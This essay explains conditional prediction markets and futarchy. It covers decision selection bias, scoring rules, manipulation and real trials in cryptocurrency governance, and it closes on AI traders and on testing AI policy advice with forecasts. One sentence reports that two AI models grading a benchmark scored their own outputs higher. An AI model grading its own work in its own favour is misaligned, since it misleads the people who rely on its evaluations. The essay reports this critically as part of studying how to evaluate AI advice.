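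Maya, a labor economist, thinks the government has a 70% chance of reaching the employment target if it adopts the subsidy, so she buys 100 contracts in the first market for $62. If the government adopts the subsidy and reaches the target, she collects $100 and makes $38. If it adopts the subsidy and misses the target, she loses $62. If it drops the subsidy, she gets her $62 back whatever happens to employment. By her estimate, she will make $8 on average if the government adopts the subsidy, and purchases like hers push the price of a contract toward 70 cents.

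The economist Robin Hanson's 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, show how to build in the refund. A bank splits each of Maya's 62 dollars into two claims, one paying $1 if the government adopts the subsidy and the other paying $1 if it doesn't. She trades the 62 "adopted" claims for 100 claims that pay $1 each if the government adopts the subsidy and reaches the target. She keeps the 62 "not adopted" claims, which refund her $62 if the government doesn't adopt the subsidy.

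The price is a forecast, so it isn't outcome feedback. Feedback arrives when the contracts pay out, and only for the option the government chose.

### Hanson's proposal

Hanson proposed using such markets to guide decisions in 1999, and later named their use in government "futarchy". He argues on the podcast Clearer Thinking that any decision has to combine information with values. Under futarchy, voters would settle the values by choosing a measure of national welfare. Markets would supply the information, and the government would adopt a policy if traders expected higher welfare with it than without it.

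Conditional prediction markets are attractive because traders lose money when they are wrong, which advisers seldom do, and anyone who can tell that the current price is wrong can profit by correcting it. Hanson's examples of decisions include moving troops, changing interest rates and dismissing a chief executive. His slides also list weaknesses, such as markets having too few traders and rich people having more influence.

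### What a dismissal reveals

Suppose a company's board is deciding whether to dismiss its chief executive. The board knows whether the company is about to win a large contract, but traders know only that it has a 30% chance of winning.

| | Share price if the chief executive stays | Share price if the chief executive goes |
|---|---|---|
| Company wins the contract (30%) | $115 | $110 |
| Company doesn't win it (70%) | $90 | $100 |
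| Average | $97.50 | $103 |

Given what traders know, they should expect dismissal to add $5.50 to the share price. But the board will keep the chief executive only if the contract is coming, so a bet conditional on keeping the chief executive pays out only when the shares are worth $115, and a bet conditional on dismissal pays out only when they are worth $100. Traders who understand this will set prices of $115 and $100, and dismissal will appear to lower the share price by $15.

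In the notation used earlier, a decision's expected effect is E[*Y*(1)] − E[*Y*(0)]. The two prices instead give

E[*Y*(1) | decision taken] − E[*Y*(0) | decision not taken].

The gap between these two quantities is decision selection bias, which here is −$20.50. It disappears if the decision depends only on what traders already know and on factors that don't help predict the outcome.

Hanson gives a geometric version of this example in *Decision Selection Bias*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He designed it as a worst case, in which the board knows the exact value of both options, and he thinks the problem is rare based on his diagrams of other cases. But those diagrams show possible relationships between the two values rather than a sample of real decisions, so they can't show how often boards or ministers act on information that traders lack.

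### Does the bias survive if the market decides?

The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight thinks conditional prediction markets have a fundamental flaw. A conditional price estimates what will happen if we see a decision taken, whereas a decision-maker needs to know what will happen because of it. People with high vitamin D levels die at a lower rate, but they also tend to be richer and thinner, so their lower death rate is weak evidence that taking vitamin D helps people live longer.

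Some of the confusion comes from reverse causation. Dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation* gives an example in which rising emissions frighten voters into demanding a climate treaty, so the treaty is associated with higher emissions even if it has no effect on them. Betting on emissions long after the decision reduces this problem, but it doesn't remove the confusion caused by hidden motives. In 2022, a market that used points instead of money gave an 18% chance of a nuclear launch that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine, and other prices implied a 5.4% chance if it didn't. A no-fly zone could itself lead to war, but declaring one might also reveal that NATO's leaders were willing to take other risks.

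One remedy is to let the prices determine the decision, so that nobody's hidden motives matter. Dynomight responds with an example of two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The coin with the higher price gets flipped. Its contracts pay $1 if it lands heads, and traders in the other coin get refunds.

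Coin A is slightly better, but coin B always lands the same way, and buyers will pay more for B if they expect someone to find out which way that is. If B always lands heads, its price rises and the buyers win. If it always lands tails, its price collapses and they get refunds.

Let *h* be the chance that B always lands heads and *r* the chance that traders find out before the market closes. If they don't find out, the market flips B as long as its price is higher. A buyer who pays *x* breaks even when

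*rh*(1 − *x*) + (1 − *r*)(*h* − *x*) = 0, or *x* = *h*/(1 − *r*(1 − *h*)).

If nobody can find out, B is worth 59 cents. It is worth just over 60 cents with a 5% chance of finding out, and 74 cents with a 50% chance. When someone ran a similar market, traders bid the trick coin well above the ordinary one.

Flipping a 59% coin instead of a 60% one hardly matters, but the error can be larger. If B had only a 45% chance of always landing heads, a 50% chance of discovery would still make it worth 62 cents. Half the time, the market would close with no discovery, and B would be flipped even though it is much worse than A.

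Some of Dynomight's readers replied that a trader who pushes B into first place can't count on a refund, because her own bid has triggered the flip. They are right if no more information is coming, since *r* is then zero and the price equals *h*. But the objection fails if discovery is likely enough. A trader who pays 60 cents for the 45% coin expects to gain 9 cents from the cases where someone finds out and lose 7.5 cents from the cases where nobody does, for a net gain of 1.5 cents.

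In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that the coin prices are biased, but replies that the bias arises only when new information appears after traders set prices and before someone decides. He proposes letting people with inside information trade, announcing the time of the decision, and using prices from just before it. If the right time to decide is uncertain, the market should include an option to wait. In the original coin example, if traders are sure to learn B's nature by next week, waiting gives an 84% chance of heads (0.59 + 0.41 × 0.60), so the "wait" contract should have a higher price than either coin's contract.

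In theory, if the closing prices alone determine the decision, traders can't learn anything from the decision that they couldn't already learn from the prices. This is harder to achieve in government, where a minister with a veto can still act on information that arrives after the market closes. Officials also have to trade heavily enough for the price to reflect what they know, and an official who plans to undermine a policy has little reason to reveal that by trading.

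### The "parasitic" argument

A harsher objection, published in 2026, is that traders can create the bias by themselves, without any insider or late information. Suppose someone proposes a giant bronze bull as a monument to prosperity. A national welfare index will stand at 100 if the economy turns out strong and 50 if it turns out weak, each equally likely, and the statue would lower it by 2 either way. But traders believe that the market approves such extravagance 80% of the time when the economy is strong and 20% of the time when it is weak. They then value the two contracts as follows:

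Approve: 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 − 2 = 88

Reject: 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 50 = 60

The market approves a harmful statue because traders see approval as a sign of good times. It could likewise reject a useful bailout because they see adoption as a sign of crisis. In this argument, futarchy is "parasitic" because traders profit by using policy to bet on the economy, while the public pays for the statue.

The argument's weak step is assuming the 80% and 20% instead of deriving them from how people trade. If the approve contract stood at 88 and the reject contract at 60 at the close, approval would be certain and would give no information about the economy. The approve contract would be worth only 73, and sellers would push its price down to that. The reject contract is worth 75, but its price could stay at 60 because everyone who trades it expects a refund.

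A trader with enough money could correct this. She could buy reject contracts from 60 up to just over 73. The market would then reject the statue, and she would hold contracts worth 75. A small trader who raised the price only to 65 would get a refund and earn nothing. The shared belief can therefore survive if no one can move the price far enough in time, which is plausible in markets with little money in them. This argument shows that the bias can occur without insiders, but not that it normally does.

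### Why honest forecasts require some random choices

An expert may also profit by lying. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager choosing between two software developers. The current forecasts give A a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and B an 80% chance. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%.

The manager pays for improvements using a logarithmic scoring rule. Someone who changes a forecast receives *b* × ln(new probability/old probability), using the probabilities assigned to the outcome that occurs, and *b* sets the stakes. With *b* at $1,000, an expert who raises the probability that A finishes on time from 60% to 70% earns $154 if it does and loses $288 if it doesn't. If 70% is the correct probability, the expert gains about $22 on average.

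But the manager will hire B, so an honest expert earns nothing. If she instead claims that B's chance is only 65%, the manager hires A, she can expect her $22, and nobody will ever check her claim about B because B wasn't hired.

In 2010, Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule can guarantee honesty in a market that always picks the option with the best forecast. Chen and her co-authors extended the result to any market in which some option may have no chance of selection. If two experts disagree only about an option that nobody will choose, both expect the same payment from any given report, so no payment rule can make each of them prefer her own true forecast.

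The remedy is to give every option some chance and divide the payment by that chance. Let *φₐ* be the probability of choosing option *a*, and *sₐ* the payment the expert would expect if that option were certain to be chosen. Her expected payment is

Σ *φₐ* × (*sₐ*/*φₐ*) = Σ *sₐ*.

The probabilities cancel, so she gains nothing by changing which option the manager favors and can gain only by making each forecast as accurate as possible. Holdouts use the same weighting for cases.

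Suppose the manager hires the favorite 95% of the time and the other developer 5% of the time. If the expert reports honestly, A has a 5% chance of being hired, but the payment on A is now 20 times as large, so she expects the same $22 from it on average. If she lies about B, she still expects $22 from A, but B now has the 5% chance, so the larger stakes apply to her false forecast. She should expect to lose about $54 on that forecast, more than twice what she gains on A.

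The larger stakes are also a drawback. If the manager hires A after an honest report, the expert wins about $3,080 or owes about $5,750, for an average gain of $22. The proof assumes she doesn't mind risk. It also covers only one forecast at a time, so someone who trades repeatedly might still mislead others early and profit from correcting them later.

Chen and her co-authors admit that a promise to hire at random is "not credible", because managers prefer the faster developer. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, add that the manager needn't fix the probabilities in advance, as long as experts believe that every option has a chance of being chosen. They also suggest that the manager could avoid randomness by giving one expert a share of the profits and following her recommendation. But this works for only one expert, so it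 loses the market's main advantage, which is combining what many people know.

### Paying out only on random decisions

Another approach keeps ordinary bets but cancels most of them. Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. On 1 to 19, traders get refunds and the decision-maker does as she likes, which can include following the prices. On 20, she decides by coin flip and the bets count. Traders therefore have to forecast each option's outcome when it is chosen at random, so the decision reveals nothing. The lottery gives the decision-maker the option she likes less only 2.5% of the time.

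Dynomight would also apply this to research. A funder could open markets on 100 expensive randomized trials, run five chosen by lottery, and use the prices on the other 95 to decide which of those to fund.

On Overcoming Bias, Hanson prefers to randomly reject 5% of the changes a government would otherwise have accepted, because dropping a good policy usually does less harm than adopting a bad one. This would do little to correct the "reject" price if the bets also counted after ordinary rejections. If a government accepts 40 of 100 proposals and then drops two of them by lottery, only two of its 62 rejections are random, and the price would mostly reflect the other 60. The bets would have to count only after random rejections, and even then the price conditional on adoption could still be biased.

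Canceling most bets also makes manipulation cheap. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* points out that trades in a void market cost the trader nothing. Suppose a government is choosing between two contractors. It decides by coin flip 1% of the time, and the bets count only in those cases. Otherwise, it picks the contractor with the higher market price 80% of the time. A contractor who would make $1 million from the job can raise its own market price by betting on itself, and it risks losing the money it bets only in the 0.5% of cases in which the coin picks it. It could lose about $158 million on its bets in those cases and still break even on average. The figure falls to about $119 million if we subtract the cases in which the government would have picked it anyway, despite a lower market price.

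In an ordinary market, other traders would profit by betting against the contractor. Hanson argues in his slides that if traders know how strongly a group wants to distort a price, the group's efforts have no effect. But betting against a distortion ties up money. Suppose a contract costs 60 cents and a trader thinks it is worth 70. If she buys 100 contracts, she expects to make $10 if the bets count. If there is only a 0.5% chance that they will count, her expected profit is 5 cents. She would do better to leave her $60 in the bank, where it would earn $2.40 in a year at 4% interest.

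One reply, from an online discussion of the 2026 argument, is "lottery collateral", in which a provider sells claims that pay $1 only if a given bet counts. If the bet has a 0.5% chance of counting, each claim should cost half a cent. The trader buys 60 of them for 30 cents and uses them to back her $60 bet. If the bet doesn't count, she loses 30 cents. If it does, the claims cover her stake and she holds contracts worth $70 by her estimate. Her expected profit is still 5 cents, but she has tied up 30 cents instead of $60.

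The provider doesn't need to keep much money idle. If it sells the same number of claims on each contractor in 100 such markets, and a lottery selects exactly one market to count, it collects 30 cents 200 times and pays out $60 once. Real demand would be less even across claims, so the provider would need reserves, and traders would have to trust it to pay. The contractor could buy the same cheap collateral. Lottery collateral removes manipulators' cost advantage over honest traders, but someone still has to notice the distortion and bet against it.

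### Betting on a signal instead of the outcome

A decision-maker can avoid choosing at random by paying forecasters to predict something she will observe whatever she decides. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, suggest using a private signal, such as the unpublished result of a small pilot. She pays forecasters according to how closely they predict the signal, and she is free to choose the option that looks best.

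When forecasters predict a noisy signal of success, the decision maker has to convert their forecasts before using them. In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations, the signal is right two thirds of the time, so an option with an 80% chance of success has only a 60% chance of producing a good signal (0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3). A 60% forecast of a good signal therefore implies an 80% chance of success. With two options to choose from, simulated forecasters learned to do about as well as a model that had all their information.

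If the decision-maker has no signal, Wang and Pfeiffer suggest getting one from an adviser who receives a share of her profits. She could also ask two people for their signals and reward them for agreeing, with a penalty for agreeing blindly. All three versions assume that people's signals are independent, apart from their shared link to the truth, and that nobody colludes. Like any surrogate, the signal can also mislead, because forecasters will predict a pilot's 90-day results even if they know the jobs won't last.

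### What a sponsor can lose

Few people will trade on an obscure policy unless someone pays them to. Hanson's solution is a program that always offers to buy and sell, with a sponsor covering its losses. Under his logarithmic market scoring rule, each trader is paid for improving on the previous forecast, using the formula from the developer example. The payments add up to the score of the last forecast minus that of the first. If the market starts with *n* equally likely outcomes and ends certain of the right one, the sponsor loses

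*b* × ln(1/(1/*n*)) = *b* ln *n*.

This is the most it can lose, however many people trade. With *b* at $1,000, the limit is $693 for a yes-or-no question and $2,303 for a question with ten possible answers.

A market that cheap gives traders little incentive to do research. Suppose an analyst could find out that a policy has a 60% chance of success when the market price implies 50%. With *b* at $1,000, correcting the price would earn her about $20 on average if the policy is adopted, so that the bets count. To make the discovery worth $1,000 to her, the sponsor would have to set *b* at about $50,000, and could then lose up to $34,400. If the government had only a 50% chance of adopting the policy, her expected reward would halve.

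Chen's remedy raises the maximum further, because the sponsor divides each payment by the option's probability.

| Lowest chance of choosing an option | Maximum loss on a yes-or-no question, *b* = $1,000 |
|---|---|
| 100% (ordinary prediction market) | $693 |
| 50% | $1,386 |
| 5% | $13,863 |
| 1% | $69,315 |

With two options, the sponsor's average loss over the lottery can't exceed $1,386 in any of the last three rows, but the sponsor needs to be able to pay the maximum loss. A fixed budget therefore sets a minimum probability for every option. If the budget is $10,000 and *b* is $1,000, each option needs at least a 6.9% chance of being chosen. A government could then pick the favorite 93% of the time when choosing between two policies, but only about 38% of the time when choosing among ten.

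Traders would find it easier to buy contracts than to sign up for debts of uncertain size. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, therefore propose contracts that pay $1 divided by the option's probability of being chosen if the government chooses that option and it succeeds, and nothing otherwise. A contract on an option with a 5% chance of being chosen might cost 60 cents and pay $20. The buyer can lose only her 60 cents, but the sponsor's loss no longer has a fixed limit. If people buy 10,000 of these contracts, they pay less than $10,000, and the sponsor could owe them $200,000. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that outside insurers could take on this risk, keeping traders' money when the unlikely option isn't chosen and paying out when it is.

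## What trials of conditional markets have found

Most trials of conditional prediction markets that have moved real money come from cryptocurrency organizations, which make many small spending decisions and see results within weeks. This makes them an easier setting for such markets than government.

### Optimism's grants contest

Optimism runs a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports its 2025 test of whether a market could choose grant recipients better than Optimism's Grants Council. The market and the council each picked five projects from the same 22, and each chosen project got 100,000 of Optimism's tokens. The goal was to raise total value locked (TVL), the dollar value of the crypto assets people deposit in a project, on Optimism's family of linked blockchains.

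Forecasters bet free play tokens on how much each project's total value locked would rise in 84 days if it got a grant. The organizers removed 4,122 suspected bots, which left 430 forecasters who made 5,898 trades. Almost 89% of these forecasters were new to Optimism's governance.

| Market's picks | Forecast rise in TVL | Council's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Rocket Pool | $59 million | 2nd |
| SuperForm | $48 million | 3rd |
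| Balancer & Beets | $47 million | 6th |
| Avantis | $44 million | Outside top 10 |
| Polynomial | $41.2 million | Outside top 10 |

The council's other three picks were Extra Finance, Gyroscope and Reservoir. The market's five gained about $32.5 million more than the council's five.

Most of that difference came from Balancer & Beets, which missed the council's top five by one point. If the council had scored it slightly higher, both lists would have included it and most of the difference would have disappeared. It did far better than the other five projects that appeared on only one list, but chance alone would put such a project on the market's list half the time. The market also picked the worst performer on either list. The two projects that both lists included are weak evidence of skill, because two random lists of five from 22 projects share at least two about 31% of the time.

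The use of the council as a control was also disputed. A participant who had voted on the council said in a reply to the findings that its members had received little more than "names on a spreadsheet", and that some voting slots had stayed blank. Optimism answered that it had advised the council to review these projects in its usual way. The participant suggested comparing the market with a random selection instead. That would be a better test of whether the market can pick projects at all, but it wouldn't show whether a well-informed council does better than the market.

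### Forecasts that overshot

The market's five forecasts add up to about $239 million, nearly eight times the same participant's estimate of the actual gain, about $31 million. Rocket Pool, the market's first choice, stayed at zero. Some forecasters had apparently confused deposits in Rocket Pool with the use of its token in other projects, which the contest didn't count.

Optimism suspects that play money encouraged inflated forecasts because forecasters had nothing to lose. But play money may not be the only cause. In *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, Servan-Schreiber (2026) says he disproved the need for real stakes in an experiment more than 20 years ago, though he earns his living from prediction markets.

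The prize rules could have done more damage by encouraging risky bets. Optimism's *Announcing Forecaster Rewards* (2025) gave percentage profit a 75% weight in ranking forecasters. Suppose a forecaster with 50 tokens can make a bet that has a 10% chance of leaving her with 400 tokens and a 90% chance of leaving her with none. The bet lowers her expected holdings to 40 tokens, but it may be her best chance of a prize. Forecasters could also bet to help a favored project win a grant.

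Forecasts can be too high and still rank projects correctly, but this ranking depended on tiny differences between forecasts. The forecasts for the fifth- and sixth-placed projects differed by less than 0.1%, and of the two, only the fifth got a grant from the market.

### Did the grants cause the growth?

Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* later used that narrow cut-off to estimate what the grants had achieved. The projects the market funded seemed to grow because of their grants, but after the analysis accounted for each project's earlier growth, the estimated effect was still positive but no longer statistically significant. The 8,514 observations came from only 22 projects, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent observations would.

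Another weakness was that the analysts compared the market's five projects with the other 17, even though the council had given the same grant to five of those 17. One was Silo, which had finished sixth in the market. If the analysis counted these five projects as having no grant, it would tend to understate the grants' effect.

Even with perfect forecasts, Optimism couldn't have told which projects a grant would help most, which is what it cared about. Suppose project A's TVL will rise by $50 million with a grant and $49 million without one, while B's will rise by $20 million with a grant and not at all without one. Under the contest's rule, A would get the grant, although a grant would add only $1 million to A's TVL and $20 million to B's. To identify projects like B, the organizers would also need markets that forecast each project's TVL without a grant.

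Butter, the company that ran the market, made the much bolder claim in *InfoFi Domain* (McKenzie-Landell, 2025) that the market's grants were 219 times as efficient as the council's, gaining $61.50 in TVL per OP token compared with $0.28. The ratio is so large mainly because the council's figure is close to zero. If the council's projects had gained another $3 million, a small amount relative to the $32.5 million gap, the ratio would have been about 10. A reviewer of Butter's proposal rightly asked for evidence of what would have happened without the grants.

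### Experiments on Manifold

Bolton Bailey tested Dynomight's two-coin example on Manifold, a play-money betting site. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article in the site's newsletter, describes the result. Bailey kept Dynomight's odds and rules. Before the market settled, traders would learn which way the trick coin always landed.

Traders soon pushed the trick coin's price to 90 cents, although its chance of heads was 59%, slightly below the ordinary coin's 60%. By the formula given earlier, that price makes sense if traders see an 84% chance of learning the coin's nature in time. Another user opened extra markets on the two coins to correct the price, but the gap remained.

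The newsletter objects that real policies don't have exactly known odds, a scheduled revelation or a single market that alone decides the outcome. These are good reasons to expect smaller errors in practice. But Bailey's market shows that ordinary traders without inside information will produce the bias when the conditions for it exist.

In a second Manifold experiment, a user called Tumbles committed to a move in each round of rock-paper-scissors, and traders then bet on which reply would help them win a best-of-seven match. The traders won 4–3. Players choosing at random would win such a match half the time, so the result is little evidence that markets make good decisions.

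Markets can also forecast the results of randomized trials, which avoids the bias because chance assigns the treatment. *0.836 Bits of Evidence In Favor of Futarchy* scores markets on two small self-run trials, one of a time-management method and one of vitamin D. That much evidence would raise confidence in futarchy from 50% to about 64%, but the author calls the calculation very bad statistical practice, and two trials are too few to support much confidence either way.

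### Markets with real money

The Uniswap Foundation, which supports a cryptocurrency exchange, used Butter's system with real money in July 2025. Traders forecast the value of the assets deposited (total value locked, or TVL) in each of four lending services on Uniswap's blockchain, and the service with the highest forecast would get $100,000 (Geer, 2025, *Conditional Funding Markets Launch for Unichain Lending Protocols*). Morpho won the money.

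*Uniswap Foundation Ecosystem Update* (Walsh, 2025) reports about $70,000 of trading and a 30-day average total value locked (TVL) of $207 million for Morpho. Butter credits the grant with $77.8 million of extra TVL. However, the foundation also lists a $250,000 grant to Morpho for lending incentives, and it was paying for other campaigns on the same blockchain. Morpho's TVL was $141 million in September, according to the update, so some of the growth may have been temporary.

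Nobody knows whether Morpho was the best choice. Euler's losing application, *Unichain growth CFM 1*, forecast an average of about $230 million if Euler got the grant. That is more than Morpho achieved, but Euler had an incentive to forecast high, and its forecast was never tested. Euler also expected to start from $184 million, which shows the problem with choosing by total TVL, because a service that is already large can win even if the grant barely helps it.

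The market was expensive for its size. The Uniswap Foundation set aside another $100,000 to attract traders over two rounds, according to its *Lending Protocol Growth Grant distributed via CFMs*. The second round was to award two grants of $400,000 and settle in November 2025, but its results are hard to find.

MetaDAO, a platform for cryptocurrency projects, has used decision markets more regularly. Traders buy and sell a project's token in two markets, one where trades take effect only if a proposal passes and one where they take effect only if it fails. The proposal passes if the token's average price is higher in the first market. Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report* says that trading on proposals reached $3.6 million in the last quarter of 2025, up from $205,000 in the quarter before.

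Blockworks' *The Market Said No* describes a serious test that these markets passed in the summer of 2026. Someone proposed to transfer $1.57 million, nearly all the money held by a project called Umbra, to their own wallet. The attacker bought tokens in the "pass" market to raise the price there and sold $103,600 worth in the "fail" market to lower the price there. Other traders then sold the overpriced tokens and bought the underpriced ones. The "pass" price ended 17% below the "fail" price, and the proposal failed.

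The trades in the "fail" market stood, so traders who had bought cheap tokens there kept them. This supports Hanson's argument that manipulation gives other traders a reason to correct the price. But emptying the treasury was obviously bad for Umbra, so the episode is weak evidence of how well traders judge less obvious proposals. The attack may also have been worth trying. It used about $135,000, and a 9% chance of getting $1.57 million would have covered the loss of all of it. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* argues that such systems need human reviewers to screen proposals, and that those reviewers could then abuse their power.

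Use of decision markets has grown, though the sums are small. *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*, an October 2026 report by the cryptocurrency investment firm Galaxy, says these markets govern $50.5 million across 22 organizations. The data site DefiLlama attributes only about $356 of MetaDAO's revenue so far in the final quarter of 2026 to conditional markets, and about $214,550 to ordinary trading.

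GnosisDAO, another cryptocurrency organization, was more cautious. In February 2026 its members approved a nine-month pilot in which voters can consult market prices but aren't bound by them. In *GIP-145*, kas.eth (2026) asked for $100,000 to support trading and defined success as more than 10 users and $20,000 of trading per market. The company running the pilot, where Hanson is chief scientist, promised a final report but doesn't seem to have published one yet.

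The pilot's accuracy test compares the conditional prices with the token's price 24 hours after each vote. This shows whether traders anticipated other traders' reactions, which may differ from the decision's lasting effect. The vote also allows decision selection bias. The pilot makes a recommendation when the two conditional prices differ by more than 1%, a low threshold for a thinly traded market. If random trading gives that difference a standard deviation of 2%, a proposal with no effect would cross the threshold about 62% of the time. A sister pilot, described in *PIP-72*, evaluates one proposal at a time to avoid dividing its money among too many proposals.

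### What public policy would add

None of these trials waited more than about three months for an outcome, so they can't show how accurately a market would predict a policy's effects five or ten years ahead. A long wait makes correcting errors less profitable, because traders could earn interest on their money elsewhere.

Suppose traders think a policy has a 59% chance of success and can earn 4% a year in a bank. A dollar paid in two years is worth 92.5 cents today, so a contract that pays a dollar then if the policy succeeds is worth 0.59 × 92.5, or 54.6 cents. The matching contract on failure is worth 0.41 × 92.5, or 37.9 cents, so betting against the policy is profitable only if the price of success is above 62.1 cents. Traders therefore can't profit by correcting a price between 54.6 and 62.1 cents.

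In the earlier wage-subsidy example, the two contracts traded at 62 and 55 cents. Both prices fall inside this range, so the apparent 7-point benefit could persist even if every trader thought the subsidy would make no difference. The range is 1 − 1/(1 + *i*)^*T* wide, where *i* is the interest rate and *T* is the wait in years.

| Years until payout | Width of the range at 4% interest |
|---|---|
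| 1 | 4 points |
| 2 | 8 points |
| 5 | 18 points |
| 10 | 32 points |
| 20 | 54 points |

A sponsor can narrow the range by paying interest on traders' stakes. Traders can also sell before the outcome is known, but they profit only if the price has moved in their favor.

Finding enough traders would be another problem. Katten and NERA's *Trading On Tomorrow* (2026) reports that one US prediction exchange was trading $4 billion a week by May 2026. At that rate, the exchange matched the total trading in Uniswap's market every 11 seconds. But *Wisdom of Crowds Rise of Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that most trading on such exchanges is speculation and that many of their markets have little money in them. A market on housing subsidies in 2036 would probably attract few traders without a large subsidy for the market itself.

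Traders and officials also have to agree on what counts as success. The confusion over Rocket Pool arose even though the contest had published a definition, and policy measures are often harder to define. Statistical offices revise employment figures, and a government can change how it counts the unemployed. Large bets also give people a reason to tamper with the measure. Servan-Schreiber mentions manipulated temperature readings among recent scandals around prediction exchanges.

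Governments would also struggle to learn whether their markets pick the better policy. If a market did so 60% of the time when choosing between two policies, showing reliably that it did better than chance would take about 194 decisions, or almost 40 years for a ministry that makes five a year. The ministry would also have to know which policy was better each time, though it would usually have tried only one.

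### AI systems as traders

AI traders could make small markets more useful by lowering the cost of research. In an earlier example, an analyst who corrected a price from 50 to 60 cents earned about $20 on average. That is less than a day of her time would cost, but more than the $2 an AI system might spend reading the evidence. None of the trials described here has separate results for AI traders. The bots that Optimism removed were probably duplicate accounts set up to collect extra tokens, so they aren't evidence about AI forecasting.

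Having many AI traders could also give false reassurance, because traders that rely on similar models share errors, as employers with the same screening model do. If the correlation between their errors is 0.8, averaging 100 forecasts cuts the variance of the error by only about 20%. A ministry that wrote its policy advice with the same model as the traders would have even less reason to treat the market price as a second opinion.

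## Testing AI policy advice against trials and forecasts

A ministry can test an AI adviser without opening a market by asking it for numerical forecasts, filing them with their dates, and checking them once the results are known. Published tests more often compare AI advice with human-written documents. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) treated the Romanian Senate's official explanations of its bills as the correct answers. *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (2026) used recommendations from reports on subjects such as care homes, and two of the AI models that graded the results gave higher marks to their own work. An AI could do well on either test by repeating officials' mistakes. *GPS-Bench* (2026), which scores simulations of AI regulation, notes that researchers have rarely compared such simulations with what actually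 happened.

### Turning advice into forecasts

Suppose an AI recommends a wage subsidy to a ministry that wants to reduce long-term unemployment, which stands at 200,000 people. Nobody can score the recommendation itself, so the ministry picks three events, each with a date, a threshold and an official statistic that will settle whether it happened. It asks the AI how likely each event is with and without the subsidy. The government then adopts the subsidy.

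| Months after adoption | Event | Forecast with subsidy | Forecast without | Did it happen? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | At least 5,000 long-term unemployed people find work that month | 90% | 60% | Yes | 0.01 |
| 12 | Long-term unemployment is below 190,000 | 70% | 45% | Yes | 0.09 |
| 36 | Long-term unemployment is below 160,000 | 60% | 35% | No | 0.36 |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecasts and the outcomes:

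*B* = (1/*n*) Σ (*pᵢ* − *oᵢ*)²,

where *pᵢ* is the forecast probability and *oᵢ* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time earns 0.25. The AI's score is 0.05 after a year and 0.15 after three. Early scores can flatter an adviser because the easiest forecasts often come due first, so the ministry should compare advisers only on forecasts with the same waiting time. It should also compare them with a simple benchmark, such as how often unemployment fell by that much in the past, or a market price if there is one.

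Another adviser might think the subsidy useless and give 90%, 70% and 60% whether or not the government adopts it. Because only the forecasts for the adopted policy get a score, that adviser would get the same 0.15 despite disagreeing with the recommendation. The Brier score measures how well an adviser predicts unemployment, but the ministry also needs to know how well the adviser predicts a policy's effect on it.

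### How many forecasts it takes

Suppose an adviser says 80% every time and is right 65% of the time. Her average Brier score will be 0.65 × 0.2² + 0.35 × 0.8² = 0.25, so in the long run she does no better than someone who always says 50%. But she has about a one in four chance of getting at least 8 of her first 10 forecasts right, which would make her look perfectly reliable. To expose her with the usual 80% chance of success and 5% risk of a false signal, the ministry needs about

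*n* = [(1.96√(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84√(0.65 × 0.35))/(0.8 − 0.65)]² ≈ 62

forecasts. An adviser who is right 80% of the time will usually get between 42 and 54 of 60 right, while the overconfident one will average 39.

These forecasts must be independent, but the three about the subsidy are not, because one recession could make all three wrong. If the errors of forecasts about the same policy have a correlation of 0.5, 60 forecasts, three per policy, contain only as much information as 60/(1 + 2 × 0.5) = 30 independent ones. The ministry would then need 120 forecasts about 40 policies, which would take eight years at five major decisions a year.

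Because AI models can share errors, human forecasters may be a more independent check than a second model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found no clear sign that AI models' errors had spread to users of the forecasting site Metaculus, though these users are more experienced than most officials who might ask an AI for advice.

### Predicting trials before the results are out

The best available test is to have the AI predict the results of randomized policy trials before anyone publishes them. A trial measures the difference between a policy and its alternative, and a policy recommendation depends on that difference. Researchers finish many trials every year, so within months an evaluator can collect evidence that would take years to get from one ministry's decisions.

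Researchers often register a trial's design publicly before they have results. The evaluator gives the AI the registered design, asks it to predict the size of each effect with a range around it, and stores the predictions until the paper appears.

In an influential early test, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 American survey experiments with 105,165 participants and 476 measured effects. They had GPT-4 simulate how a representative sample of Americans would respond to each version of a survey. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, at least as good as human forecasters achieved. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) notes that some of the experiments were unpublished, so GPT-4 can't have remembered all the results.

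A high correlation shows that a model can rank treatments, but not that its predicted effect sizes are right. If every forecast were double the true effect, the correlation would still be 1. A ministry that relied on those forecasts would choose the best option but might spend more on it than it was worth.

Human experts tend to make this kind of error. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) studied 53,298 forecasts about 100 projects on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where people predict research results. In the 66 projects with results, forecasters overestimated effects on average, although their average forecast was a good guide to which effects were larger. Academics did slightly better than others, but experts in the relevant field did no better than other academics, and more confident forecasters tended to be less accurate. DellaVigna and Vivalt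 recommend shrinking forecasts toward zero and giving more weight to forecasters with good records. A ministry could treat AI forecasts the same way once it had enough results to know how much to shrink them.

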